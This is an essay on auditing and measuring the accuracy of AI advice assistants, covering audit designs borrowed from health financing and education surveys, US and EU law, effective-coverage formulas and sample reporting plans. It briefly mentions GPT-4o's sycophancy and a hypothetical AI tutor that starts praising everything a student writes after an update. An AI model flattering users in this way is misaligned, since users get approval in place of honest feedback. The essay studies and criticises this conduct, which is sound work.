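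*Using supervised learning to select audit targets in performance-based financing in health* (Grover, Bauhoff and Friedman, 2019) describes Burundi's audit system. Every three months, auditors visit a random quarter of the health centres in four randomly chosen districts. A centre whose figures are off by more than 5% should pay a fine, and one off by 10–20% loses a tenth of its bonus.

Counter-verification took about 1% of spending in Burundi, and a single round took 1.5% of a $15 million pilot in Zambia. Verification as a whole costs far more. *Exploring implementation practices in results-based financing* (Antony, Bertone and Barthes, 2017) puts it at 16% of programme costs in Burundi and about 50 cents for every dollar of bonus in Benin, where all three authors worked on the programme.

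Benin got little for this money. Verification took two thirds of the field staff's time, and clinics sometimes waited eight months for their bonuses. Community organisations visited villages to check that patients in the registers existed and had received the recorded care. In one round they failed to trace between 12% and 47% of the patients, but officials rarely penalised clinics, and nobody analysed the answers about patient satisfaction. The programme later suspended these visits.

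A second layer of checking doesn't guarantee improvement. In *Counter-verification in performance-based financing*, Kiendrébéogo, Bediakon and colleagues (2025) reviewed 14 rounds of second checks in Côte d'Ivoire between 2020 and 2023. The programme tolerated a 10% gap between the first check and the second. The average gap in the number of services at primary clinics was within that limit in only four rounds, with no clear trend. Poor record-keeping was a main cause, and clinics often hadn't acted on earlier recommendations.

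Gorman, in a University of Washington dissertation, points out that many programmes base payments on checks of whether records match each other, not whether the services took place. The records could match perfectly even if nobody had received care. An audit of an AI company can have the same weakness if the auditor confirms that staff followed the company's review procedure but doesn't check whether the answers were right.

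### Whether to sample by risk

Auditors could save money by visiting the clinics most likely to over-report. Grover and colleagues tested this on past data from 140 Zambian clinics, of which 15–23% had over-reported by at least 10% in any given quarter. Random visits would have found over-reporting at about the same rate. When a random forest, a machine-learning method, flagged a clinic as an over-reporter, it was right about 77–89% of the time. The researchers estimate that choosing clinics this way would cut the net cost of a visit from $2,039 to $728.

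Both figures are doubtful. The model's inputs included the verified service counts as well as the clinics' own, but an auditor doesn't have the verified counts before visiting. The saving per visit comes entirely from penalties. A visit costs $2,400 either way in the example, but with better targeting, more of the visited clinics lose their $1,900 bonus. In a country like Benin, where officials rarely impose penalties, most of that saving would disappear.

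A simpler and more convincing rule is to choose clinics mainly from those that over-reported in the previous quarter. This would have found over-reporting in 39–45% of visits, about two to three times the rate for random visits. An auditor of AI advice could similarly return to subjects where an assistant made mistakes last time. Some of the sample must still be random, because an assistant can start making mistakes in subjects it used to get right.

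### Learning tests by volunteers

Outsiders can also check official figures without asking for anyone's records. In India, volunteers for the Annual Status of Education Report (ASER) go from house to house in randomly chosen villages and ask children to read and do simple sums. The survey covers about 320,000 children a year, according to Johnson and Parrado. The government's National Achievement Survey gave written tests in schools to about 2.2 million pupils in 2017.

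The official survey was much larger than the household surveys and produced much higher averages, but the results aren't directly comparable. The ASER Centre notes that they use different metrics, and that the official tests measured what pupils should know in their grade rather than basic skills. School tests also miss children who are absent or have dropped out. India Development Review's *How reliable is India's learning outcomes data?* therefore adds a third source, the India Human Development Survey, which used ASER's test but paid its surveyors instead of using volunteers. If these two independent surveys agree, ASER's use of volunteers is unlikely to be distorting its results.

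ASER takes no government money and relies on donations, according to ACER, an Australian education research organisation. The ASER Centre (2022) reports that more than 15 countries have adopted the model. The model works partly because the test is so simple that a volunteer can mark it and a parent can understand the result.

Volunteers could test AI advice in the same way, by asking a fixed set of questions on their own phones, in their own languages, and sending screenshots to experts for marking. This would suit questions with short answers, such as a voting deadline or the dose of a common medicine. It would also show what people see on old phones and free accounts, which a laboratory test can miss. Like undercover tests, it wouldn't give an overall error rate.

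### Logs, samples, fees and publication

An audit of real conversations needs the company's logs, and the auditor has to know that the company has handed over all of them. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical solution to a similar problem, which is for an employer to secretly add $20 to a cash register and see whether the cashier reports it. Auditors could hold conversations with the assistant from ordinary accounts and later check that these appear in the logs unchanged. If a company left out 10% of conversations at random, an auditor who had planted 30 would have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing.

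The auditor should also draw the sample, and only after the period under review has ended. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditors were coming and could switch on their pollution controls for the day. A company can't improve answers it has already given, but if its staff choose which ones the auditor sees, they can leave out the bad ones.

The companies can still pay for the audits, as long as they don't control the fee or choose the auditor. Duflo and colleagues proposed charging Gujarat's plants and having the regulator assign auditors. For AI advice, a regulator or independent fund could collect a levy based on the number of users, assign auditors at random, and pay other people to recheck a fifth of the auditors' work.

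Keeping auditors independent would be harder than in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms worked, because a few AI companies could be the main customers for everyone qualified to audit them, including for consulting work. Paying for accuracy would also be harder. It makes sense for a smoke reading, but experts can reasonably disagree about an answer, and paying markers to agree with the back-checker could teach them to guess the back-checker's opinion. It would be safer to pay bonuses only for questions with a clear right answer.

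Auditors need the right to publish. If a company can veto publication, the public will see mostly good results, as on leaderboards where developers publish only their best score. The company should have time to point out factual errors but no power to stop the report. Registering each audit before it starts would make a missing report obvious.

| Tester | Access to logs | Who usually pays | Interest in the result |
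|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Full | The company | Wants a low error rate |
| Firm that sells testing | Only if a client allows it | Clients or investors | Wants to please clients, or to show that they need its product |
| Broadcaster or non-profit | Usually none | Members, donors or licence-fee payers | May be campaigning on the subject |
| Public body | By law or agreement | Taxpayers | May have approved or promoted the service |

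A test can be sound even when the tester has an interest in the result. AI companies can run tests that nobody else can, and OpenAI published a detailed account of its own failure to catch GPT-4o's sycophancy. The EBU and BBC have a stake in how AI companies use journalism, but they hid the assistants' names from the people marking the answers. Their test was better protected against bias than many that companies ran with full access to the logs.

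Outside testers without access to a company's logs can't easily defend their results when the company disputes them. Anthropic objected that a test of election answers had partly used its developer interface, and the non-profit behind the test had no record of what ordinary users had received. A public body could demand that record, but public bodies have conflicts of interest too. Utah's AI office, for example, agreed to the prescribing pilots and decides whether they may expand. The most convincing result would come from testers with opposing interests who mark the same random sample and reach a similar error rate.

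### What the law requires

Illinois has the first US state law that requires outside audits of leading AI developers. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It applies to companies with revenue above $500 million that develop the most advanced models (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The yearly audits begin in January 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

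*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that these audits check whether a developer follows its own plan for catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control. They won't cover everyday accuracy, so an assistant could give thousands of parents the wrong dose of paracetamol without affecting the audit result.

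The developer also hires the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. Banning auditors from having a financial interest in the developer is useful, but an auditor who owns no shares may still want next year's contract. Under a draft federal bill, the government would license auditors (DLA Piper, 2026), but developers would still hire them. Gujarat also certified its auditors, and they still falsified more than a quarter of the readings.

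California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Both laws concern severe risks. According to the law firm Akerman, neither has a clear way to verify that a developer is following its plan. New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations that industry strongly influenced.

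The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to state how accurate those systems are and to monitor their performance after release. The high-risk list includes systems that mark exams or sort emergency patients, but usually not assistants that answer general questions about health or farming. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, which were originally due to start in August 2026.

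Medical device rules require the most checking. In the EU, makers need clinical evidence before they sell a device and must keep collecting data on how it performs. In the United States, they must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. But whether software counts as a device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. A symptom checker may have to meet these rules while a general chatbot that answers the same question does not.

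| Rules | Main duty | Do they cover a wrong dose from a general assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yearly outside audit from 2028 | No, catastrophic risks only |
| California and New York | Published safety plans and incident reports | No, severe risks only |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Stated accuracy and monitoring after release | Usually not |
| Medical devices | Clinical evidence, monitoring or injury reports | Only if the maker intends it for medical use |

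### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Companies have a good case on privacy, because people tell assistants about illnesses and debts, and removing names doesn't always hide who they are. But a company can let auditors read a sample of conversations on its premises, with personal details removed, and take away only the scores. It can ask users' permission for cases where those details matter. The Illinois law already gives auditors access to the materials they need while binding them to the developer's security and confidentiality rules, as DLA Piper explains. Auditors could work under similar terms when checking ordinary answers. Undercover tests avoid the privacy problem because the testers write the questions.

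The argument about trade secrets is weaker. To mark an answer, an auditor needs the conversation, the date, the user's location and the model version, but not the model's internal workings or training data. Publishing an error rate reveals little that a competitor couldn't learn by testing the public product, though a company may have good reason to keep the causes of its errors secret.

Whether a service can afford these checks depends on its size. If two experts each spend five minutes on each of 1,200 conversations, at $100 an hour, the work takes 200 hours and costs $20,000. Back-checking a fifth of the sample in the same way adds $4,000. Doing this every quarter for ten subjects would cost $960,000 a year before administrative costs. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, that is about 0.2% of revenue, but a small non-profit might have to close its service.

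A small service could instead audit one dangerous subject a year, and the donor could pay for it. Benin's experience suggests the donor should first decide what will happen if the results are bad.

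## Combining the measures into figures a deployer can report

A company, ministry or charity that has measured every step from question to outcome could combine the results into a single effective coverage figure, as in health care. For AI advice, this would be the share of people needing advice who ask the assistant, get a correct answer, act on it and end up better off than they would otherwise have been.

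### An effective coverage figure for AI advice

Suppose 1,000,000 people in a country need advice on a minor illness in one year. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens to them under two versions of an assistant.

| | Original version | Expanded version |
|---|---|---|
| Need advice | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Ask the assistant | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Get a correct answer | 340,000 (85%) | 360,000 (60%) |
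| Act on the correct answer | 204,000 (60%) | 216,000 (60%) |
| **Gain from it** | **102,000 (50%)** | **108,000 (50%)** |
| Get a wrong answer | 60,000 | 240,000 |
| Act on the wrong answer | 30,000 (50%) | 120,000 (50%) |
| **Come to harm** | **15,000 (50%)** | **60,000 (50%)** |
| **Net benefit** | **87,000** | **48,000** |

The original version reaches 40% of the people in need, but its effective coverage is only 10.2%, or 8.7% after subtracting the people who come to harm. In general:

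- people who gain = N × r × c × u × b
- people who come to harm = N × r × (1 − c) × w × h

Here N is the number of people in need, r is the share of them who ask, and c is the share of askers who get a correct answer. Of the people who get a correct answer, a share u act on it, and a share b of those gain. Of the people who get a wrong answer, a share w act on it, and a share h of those come to harm.

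The expanded version might result from switching to a cheaper model in order to drop a subscription fee. It has 200,000 more users, but the net benefit falls by almost half because four times as many people are harmed, while the number who gain rises only slightly. A coverage figure that counted only gains would rise from 10.2% to 10.8%, making the change look like an improvement. With 600,000 users, the assistant would have to answer about 72% of them correctly to match the original's net benefit.

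### Which inputs are hardest to estimate

The company can estimate how many people ask from its logs, and how many get a correct answer by marking a sample of conversations. The other inputs are harder to measure. Estimating how many people need advice takes a household survey, and estimating uptake means following up with users, separately for right and wrong answers. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people adopted moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly. Uptake of wrong answers (w) may therefore be lower than uptake of right ones (u), though it may not be if the wrong answers are just as well argued.

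Estimating the share of users who gain usually takes a trial. The share who are harmed is harder to estimate, because researchers can only study mistakes the assistant happens to make. A sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about 150 wrong answers, and users would have acted on only about 75 of them. If reviewers find a dangerous answer in time, they have to warn the user, which changes the outcome they wanted to measure.

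### How the uncertainty multiplies

Multiplying several estimates also combines their errors. *Improving estimates of the burden of severe acute malnutrition* gives a formula for an interval around the product of two proportions. It can be extended to four inputs, as long as their errors are independent:

- s² = the sum of (standard error ÷ estimate)² for each input
- 95% interval = estimate ÷ k to estimate × k, where k = e^(1.96 × s)

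Suppose the company surveys 1,000 people in need, marks 1,000 conversations and follows up 400 users who got correct answers. A trial estimates the share who gain at 50%, with an interval of 30% to 70%. The contributions to s² are 0.0015 for reach, 0.0002 for correctness, 0.0017 for uptake and 0.0416 for the share who gain. That makes k about 1.5, so effective coverage could be from 6.7% to 15.5%.

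The trial accounts for more than nine tenths of s², so marking ten times as many conversations would hardly narrow the interval. Knowing the exact share who gain would narrow it to between 9.1% and 11.4%. Deployers may be tempted to leave out the least certain input. *Methodological considerations for linking household and healthcare provider data* found a similar omission in health research, where most studies that combined household surveys with data on clinics counted the sampling error in the surveys but ignored the error in the clinic data.

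The formula accounts only for random error. If each of the four inputs were 10% too high, for example because satisfied users are more likely to answer surveys, the company would report 14.9% instead of 10.2%, and a larger sample wouldn't correct this.

Comparisons between versions can be more reliable than the figures themselves. With the other inputs unchanged, the expanded version has a lower net benefit than the original if more than about 7% of the people who act on wrong advice come to harm. The company can therefore see that the expansion was probably a mistake without knowing the exact share.

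### The case against a single index

*Composite measures of quality of health care* points out that a single figure makes it easier to compare and choose providers. A minister choosing among five services may not want to study thirty numbers.

These figures depend on weights that someone has to choose, and readers may not notice the choice. In a net benefit of 87,000, one person harmed cancels out one person helped. If each harm counted as much as five gains, the original version would score 27,000 and the expanded version −192,000.

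Evidence from health care is mixed on how much such choices matter. *Measuring Quality of Public Hospitals in Croatia Using a Multi-Criteria Approach* cites an analysis in which subtle changes in data or method moved some hospitals almost halfway across a league table. *Quality of maternal obstetric and neonatal care in low-income countries* tried several ways of building an index and found that they ranked facilities fairly consistently, though it warns that another sample might have shown larger differences.

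A single index also gives a company more ways to improve its score without improving its advice. The company could advertise until 500,000 people ask, assume that the new users benefit as much as the old ones, and report a quarter more net benefit. It could also count only the people in need who own smartphones. If they made up half of everyone in need, effective coverage would double to 20.4%.

Most importantly, subtracting the number of people harmed from the number helped gives a figure that doesn't show how many were harmed. A service that helps 87,000 people and harms nobody has the same net benefit as one that helps 102,000 and harms 15,000. The harm may also fall mainly on one group. Experts quoted in the Center for Global Development's *The London Convening* warned that a product can benefit the average user while harming women or vulnerable people.

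It is better to publish a short table with one figure for each step, together with a limit on severe errors that a service must meet however good its other figures are. In this example, the limit is 0.2% of answers:

| | Original version | Expanded version |
|---|---|---|
| People in need who ask | 40% | 60% |
| Users who get a correct answer | 85% | 60% |
| Users who act on a correct answer | 60% | 60% |
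| Those who gain from acting on it | 50% | 50% |
| People who come to harm | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| Severe errors in 3,000 answers | 0 | 9 |
| Upper bound on severe error rate | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Meets the limit | Yes | No |

Each figure also needs an interval, a date and a model version. Readers who want an index can still multiply the figures and choose their own weights.

Temina Madon, who runs The Agency Fund, a funder of non-profits, has proposed a similar format called a product card. In the Center for Global Development's *Evaluating AI* (2025), she compares it to a nutrition label. She says it should describe a product's inputs and design, how people use it and, if available, the results of impact evaluations. A card with usage figures but no error rate would still leave readers unable to tell how often the product's advice is wrong.

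### The Generative AI Evaluation Playbook

The closest thing to a shared standard for collecting such figures is the *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook*, which The Agency Fund, the Center for Global Development and the research organisation IDinsight published in April 2026. Thirty experts in fields such as computer science, psychology and economics helped to develop it. Sheng Chia and Ohlenburg set out its four levels, with a minimum standard for each:

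| Level | Question | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the system perform as intended? | 30–50 test items, expert review, a safety measure and pass marks |
| 2. Product | Do people use it and come back? | Automatic logging, the share who use it once and repeatedly, user interviews and A/B tests |
| 3. User | Does it change what people think, feel or do? | One behavioural measure, a short survey, an early warning of harm and a check outside the app |
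| 4. Impact | Does it improve lives? | A comparison group, a large enough sample, version control and cost data |

The minimum standards are useful because many charities and governments can't afford more. But 50 test items are too few to establish the 85% used in the coverage calculation. If an assistant gets 43 right, its true score on questions of that kind could be from 74% to 93%. The most important omission is that the standards don't require anyone to mark a random sample of real conversations. In languages such as Swahili and Hausa, even tests of the model often rely on small samples, according to The Agency Fund's *Agency Fund Accelerator*.

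Giving engagement its own level makes sense because measuring it leads to practical improvements. The Center for Global Development reports that the share of people who completed sign-up for FarmerChat rose by 21% when Digital Green removed its lengthy registration requirements. A separate level also makes it harder to present retention as evidence of benefit.

Teams risk measuring only engagement because the data are cheap to collect and arrive quickly. Gandolfi's *What is an experiment worth?* describes six experiments that non-profits ran on a free platform, with about 700 to 29,000 people each. Most of them measured engagement. Noora Health, for example, more than doubled new mothers' responses to its health messages by adding buttons and prompts, but the article doesn't report whether the mothers or their babies were healthier. One of the six measured an outcome beyond engagement and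 found that an extra support call to parents raised children's homework completion by 36%.

### When to run the trial

The Playbook grew out of *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* (Abrol, Chia and colleagues, 2025), which treats a trial as the last of the four levels. It advises funders not to ask for impact evaluations prematurely, since a tool that gives unreliable answers or that nobody uses is unlikely to improve anyone's life. A trial can also mislead if nobody has tracked the model's behaviour. Chia gives the example of an AI tutor that teaches well until an update makes it praise everything a student writes. A trial before the update might find that AI helps learning, and a trial after it that AI harms learning, without anyone knowing why.

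IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* proposes a cycle instead:

1. Check that the model and the product work.
2. Run a trial to find out how much the product helps.
3. Test changes with quick A/B experiments, using early measures that the trial has shown to predict the outcome.
4. When the product, its users or their alternatives have changed a lot, run a new trial.

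The disagreement is smaller than it may seem. IDinsight also advises against measuring impact too early, wants signs of changed behaviour before the first trial, and calls its order only "slightly different". The main difference is that IDinsight also uses trials to learn which early measures are worth tracking. Without a trial, a team could spend a year improving a measure unrelated to health or income.

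That is a strong argument for running the first trial as soon as the product is reasonably stable. IDinsight also suggests adding the gains from later A/B tests to the trial's result to get a rough running total, but acknowledges that this rests on strong assumptions. For example, a trial might find that an app raises harvests by 5%, and two later changes might each add 1%. The total is 7% only if the original 5% still holds and the effects of the changes don't overlap.

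IDinsight's other publications make differing recommendations. *Bringing implementation science to AI* recommends delaying the trial until a further check shows that the people and institutions around the tool can act on its advice. For example, a tool might correctly identify high-risk pregnancies when the nearest hospital has no room for more patients. J-PAL's *AI for social good* describes a similar problem in India, where a tool detected tax fraud more accurately than existing methods but didn't raise revenue, partly because officials couldn't easily act on its findings.

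IDinsight's *Governing AI* (2026) advises governments to track measures such as consultation time instead of waiting years for a definitive study. But shorter consultations could mean that doctors are working efficiently or that they have stopped asking questions, and finding out which requires a study of patients.

Few teams follow a strict order. Fuletra and You (2026), in *How AI evaluation works in practice*, interviewed organisations that build AI services and found that they usually start with whatever worries them most. Cliniva, which provides health care for women, tested whether users liked a rough WhatsApp prototype before rigorously testing its answers. Testing with users early is a quick way to avoid building something nobody wants, but with health advice it is safe only if a clinician checks the replies.

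The warning against premature trials is convincing for a prototype with 200 users but much weaker for a service with a million, because its advice is already affecting them. Waiting also makes a trial harder to run, because once everyone has access, no one is left to serve as a comparison group.

Development can continue during a trial. Madon describes a trial by Rocket Learning, an Indian early-education organisation, which kept improving its product throughout. The measured benefit grew between the middle and the end of the trial, though children had also been using the product for longer by then.

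### The UK government's guidance

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) is more favourable to early experiments. It tells public bodies to plan the evaluation while designing the service, and to consider an experiment before any other method. Because these bodies deliver AI digitally, they can randomise which people get it, when people get it, or which people are encouraged to use it. The guidance recommends rapid evaluations during roll-out and a full one afterwards, with repeats if the service changes substantially.

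One of its invented examples shows how small an early experiment can be. During the first phase of roll-out, a department randomly gives some civil servants an AI tool for writing briefing notes. Those with the tool take 3 hours 15 minutes per note, the others take 4 hours 55 minutes, and experts give the two groups' notes almost the same ratings. An experiment like this avoids most of the argument over timing because it measures something that changes within weeks.

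Unlike the Playbook, the guidance doesn't explain how to test the model itself, and another of its examples shows why the two kinds of testing should be combined. In this example, evaluators judge a government website's chatbot mainly by user satisfaction and the number of calls to a helpline. Confident wrong answers could improve both measures, since people who think they have the right answer have no reason to call. The guidance mentions a separate test of the chatbot's accuracy, but the evaluators don't use its results in their conclusions.

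In a third example, the guidance makes a mistake that counting the people harmed would have prevented. Officers using an AI fraud detector reject 10% of about 20,000 grant applications, while officers without it reject 5% of another 20,000. Appeals overturn the same share of rejections in both groups, and the guidance concludes that the AI did not cause more rejections of legitimate applications. But the AI group rejects 2,000 applications and the other group 1,000. If appeals overturn 3% of rejections in each group, the AI group wrongly rejects 60 people and the other group 30.

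### A reporting plan for two services

How much a deployer should measure depends mainly on how much damage a wrong answer can do. The plan below is for two imaginary services, a gardening assistant with 50,000 users a year and an assistant that advises parents on children's medicines, with 400,000 users. The costs are rough assumptions, based on paying experts $100 an hour and allowing five minutes to mark each conversation.

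| | Gardening | Children's medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Monthly user count from logs; almost free | Monthly user count, plus a yearly survey of 1,000 parents; $20,000 |
| Test before each release | 50 questions, one expert, four releases a year; $1,700 | 300 questions, two experts, six releases a year; $30,000 |
| Error rate in real conversations | 300 at random, twice a year, one expert; $5,000 | 1,200 every quarter, including 750 about doses, two experts and back-checks; $96,000 |
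| Undercover users | None | 200 conversations every quarter; $33,000 |
| Uptake and harm | Yearly survey with 400 replies; $2,000 | 1,000 users phoned twice a year; $40,000 |
| Outcome | Hold-out group for major new features; almost free | Trial every three years at $600,000; $200,000 a year |
| Yearly total | About $9,000, or 17 cents per user | About $420,000, or just over $1 per user |

If the gardening assistant is right 85% of the time, each sample gives its error rate to within about 4 percentage points, which is enough to notice a serious decline. The assistant can still do severe harm if it says that a poisonous plant is edible. Questions about whether a plant is edible are probably too rare to show up in a random sample, so they should make up a good part of the 50 test questions. A trial to find out whether people's tomatoes have improved is unnecessary unless a government wants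 to pay for the service.

The medicines assistant needs a strict rule for severe errors. For example, it could stop answering questions about doses if reviewers find even one severe error among the quarter's 750 dose conversations, and resume once the company has found and fixed the cause. This rule would stop the answers in about 53% of quarters if the true rate of severe errors were one in 1,000, and in about 7% if it were one in 10,000. A quarter without severe errors puts the upper bound on their rate in dose conversations at 0.4%. A full year without any lowers it to 0.1%, but only if the company has kept the same model.

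Both services should publish their figures on fixed dates, whether the results are good or bad, and grade a new sample after any major model change. For the medicines assistant, the trial accounts for nearly half the cost. If its owner can't afford a trial, several similar services could share one, or a health ministry could pay for it. The owner should cut the review of dose conversations last, because it is the only part of the plan that regularly checks what real parents are told.
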